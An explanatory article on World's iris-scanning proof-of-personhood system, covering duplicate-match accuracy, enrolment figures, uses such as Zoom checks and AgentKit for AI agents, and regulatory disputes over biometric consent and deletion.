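With a million people enrolled, the either-eye rule would wrongly refuse 86% of newcomers. Even with better scanners, it fails at a few million users, so the white paper concludes that World needs the both-eyes rule to enrol billions. That rule lets more cheats through, though on these figures someone would still need about 100 attempts to get a second credential. A program could easily make 100 attempts at a CAPTCHA, but each of these attempts requires a visit to an Orb.

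The simple multiplication is valid only if the system never changes its standard for a match. Daugman, who invented the iris codes on which World's are based, advises lowering the permitted share of differing bits as the database grows. Each reduction of one percentage point makes false matches almost ten times rarer. At 30% they occur about once in 1.1 billion comparisons of single eyes, and at 28% about once in 92 billion. Tests by the US standards institute NIST, including one with 1.2 trillion comparisons, roughly confirmed his predictions. With the stricter standard, the system misses few additional duplicates. *Why False Match Probability does not Accumulate in Large Database Searches* reports that a system in the United Arab Emirates made three billion comparisons a day without a false match.

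Daugman calculates that with both eyes and a 29% limit, even one false match among 12 billion people would be unlikely. His figures are for a shorter code than World's, so they indicate how accurate iris recognition can be but don't measure the Orb's accuracy.

Duplicate enrolments are harder to count, because one that the system misses looks like a new person. Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption* warns that eye disorders and alcohol, which dilates the pupils, may make iris scans less accurate. A failed match would give the same person a second credential, rather than locking out the rightful user as it does in a login system. Wang and colleagues found that people who changed their appearance escaped a facial duplicate check in 1.8% of attempts, but the rate for irises may be very different.

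### How many people have enrolled

The counter on Tools for Humanity's website showed 18,038,855 "unique humans" at the end of May 2026. In October, Xataka's *La empresa biométrica de Sam Altman hace su primer gran movimiento* still gave the company's figure as more than 18 million. Some published totals are higher because they include people who have the app but have never visited an Orb. In April 2025, for example, there were 26.1 million World IDs but only 12.35 million verified people, according to Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven’t scanned their eyeballs*.

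Growth seems to have slowed sharply. The number of verified people rose by about 5.5 million in the year to April 2026, reaching 17.9 million of the billion World is aiming for. At that pace, the total would have passed 20 million by October.

The slowdown came as Tools for Humanity changed its plans. Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof-of-humanity* reports that the company laid off staff and decided to shrink its operations in most countries, and that it will charge apps that check World IDs. It also plans to let people use the Orb without staff present. That would make enrolment cheaper, but nobody would be there to notice tampering with the device or repeated attempts.

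### Where people can use a World ID

The companies that have adopted World ID mostly offer it as an extra. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reported in April that the dating app Tinder was extending to the United States a Japanese trial that let users show a real person was behind their profile. World also announced a tool for reserving concert tickets for verified people, and was working with the software companies Okta and Vercel on ways to confirm that a person had approved an AI system's actions.

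In 2025, Engadget's *Sam Altman's eyeball-scanning ID technology debuts in the US* listed Reddit and the game Minecraft among the platforms where people could log in with a World ID. An optional World ID login does little to keep out bots, because they can still log in the ordinary way. A platform that made World ID compulsory would shut out nearly all its users, since only about 1.1 million people in North America had one in March 2026.

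Compulsory checks are more practical inside a company, which can put an Orb in the office and tell its staff to use it. On 18 October 2026 World announced a package for banking and finance. According to The Indian Express, the first partners are Bain Capital, OpenExchange, Outtake, Pantera Capital and VanEck Funds. These are mostly investment and technology firms, and none is a bank.

The package includes a check for Zoom video calls. World promotes it by citing an employee of the engineering firm Arup who transferred $25.6 million in 2024 after a call in which everyone else was a deepfake. According to Clubic, the participant links their World ID to their Zoom account and, during the call, takes a selfie in World's app. Software compares the selfie with the picture the Orb took and with the video the others are watching. If all three show the same person, a badge appears.

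This avoids the need to spot fakes from flaws in the picture, which gets harder as fakes improve. But the Arup employee needed to know that the person on the screen was a particular colleague. Proof of personhood alone doesn't show that, because any of 18 million people can prove they are human. The badge helps identify a colleague only if the company has made sure that the Zoom account belongs to that colleague.

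World's app also offers two weaker checks, one using an official document and the other a selfie. A business that accepts a proof from the app needs to know which check the user passed, because only the Orb compares a new user's irises with those of everyone already enrolled.

### What an agent's proof tells a website

In March 2026 World released a trial version of AgentKit, which lets a verified person delegate their proof to an AI agent. PYMNTS's *World and Coinbase Turn AI Agents Into Trusted Shoppers* says the companies behind it call these "human-backed agents".

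The search service Exa uses AgentKit to give agents a free allowance. Its documentation, Exa's *World AgentKit*, describes the procedure:

1. The owner registers the agent's digital wallet, which holds a secret key, in a public register called AgentBook, and confirms this in World's app.
2. The agent asks Exa for a search. Exa replies with a price and a challenge.
3. The agent signs the challenge with its key.
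4. Exa checks the signature and looks up the wallet in AgentBook, which returns an anonymous identifier for the person behind it.
5. If that person has made fewer than 100 free searches this month, the search is free. Otherwise the agent has to pay.

Exa learns that a verified person registered this agent, and which other agents have the same owner. All of a person's agents share one allowance, so someone who wants 100,000 free searches a month needs 1,000 verified people. Unchained's *World expands AgentKit* describes how World demonstrated the same principle with a giveaway of 500 hats. Agents found the shop, applied the discount and placed the orders, and each verified person could get only one hat.

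A website cannot learn from the proof who the agent's owner is, what the owner asked the agent to do, or whether the agent is following those instructions. It also cannot confirm that the owner is still in control, since the owner may have rented out their credential or had the agent's key stolen. Web Bot Auth signatures identify an agent's operator but not how many people are behind the operator's agents, so a website might want both the proof and a signature. Cloudflare launched a competing agent ID in August 2026.

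AgentKit also seems to give up some of the privacy that World ID offers people. Adler and colleagues wanted people to have a different pseudonym for each website, so that websites could not combine their records on a person. According to Exa, AgentKit's identifier comes from a public register and is the same for all of a person's agents. Two websites that look up those agents would therefore get the same identifier and could link the agents' visits.

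### Regulators and the right to be forgotten

European data-protection law treats biometric data used to identify people as especially sensitive. World relied on consent, which the law requires to be informed, explicit, freely given, and as easy to withdraw as to give. Regulators have found problems with World's handling of each requirement.

In March 2024 Spain became the first European Union country to act against World. Its data-protection authority used an emergency power to halt the company's collection and use of personal data, after complaints that World gave people too little information, scanned minors and did not let users withdraw consent. More than 400,000 people in Spain had already enrolled, according to Xataka.

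World's lead regulator in the EU is the authority in Bavaria, where the company has its European base. In December 2024 it ordered World to provide a proper way to delete data, erase some records it had collected without a sufficient legal basis, and get explicit consent for certain steps. World appealed and stayed in Germany, one of the five countries it now plans to concentrate on.

In May 2025, Kenya's High Court ruled that World had collected biometric data unlawfully, because it had not carried out the required impact assessment and had used cryptocurrency to induce people to consent. The court gave the company seven days to delete the data. In Brazil, the data-protection authority banned payment for scans in January 2025, and a parliamentary commission extended its investigation that September, as Biometric Update reported. Biometric Update also lists Hong Kong, Portugal and South Korea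 among the places where regulators have opposed the project.

World's main reply is that it deletes the iris images and that nobody can read the codes. Its product chief, Tiago Sada, told Fortune that "everything is open source and auditable" (Nusca, 2026, *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'*), although on its own website Tools for Humanity says only that much of the Orb is open source.

In its German appeal, World also argued that splitting the codes makes them anonymous, which would put them outside data-protection law. Splitting does make the codes much harder to steal or misuse, but they are better described as confidential than anonymous. The system is meant to recognise eyes that have been scanned before, and it can do that only if the shares, taken together, still single out one person.

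Deletion is difficult for any system that limits each person to one credential. If World erases a person's code completely, that person can enrol again and get a second credential. Preventing this requires World to keep some information about the person, which makes the deletion incomplete. A waiting period before deletion would slow repeat enrolment but not prevent it.

### Is consent free if it is paid for?

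World gave cryptocurrency to people who enrolled, and kept doing so when it opened in the United States in 2025. In its defence, people accept money for many things they would not otherwise do, such as joining medical trials, and few would call all such agreements involuntary. A new network also has little to offer its first members, so paying them is an obvious way to start.

The Brazilian authority objected that payment can interfere with a free choice, especially for people in need. Someone who badly needs the money may give little thought to what happens to the scan, and cannot replace their irises if something goes wrong. A sum that is trivial to one person may be hard for another to refuse. Payment also attracts the people most likely to rent out their credential afterwards, which weakens the system even if their consent to the scan was valid.

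Tools for Humanity now hopes to earn its money from businesses, which could make payments to users less important. But an employee whose office has an Orb and whose job depends on joining verified calls may find it harder to refuse a scan than someone offered cryptocurrency in a shopping centre.
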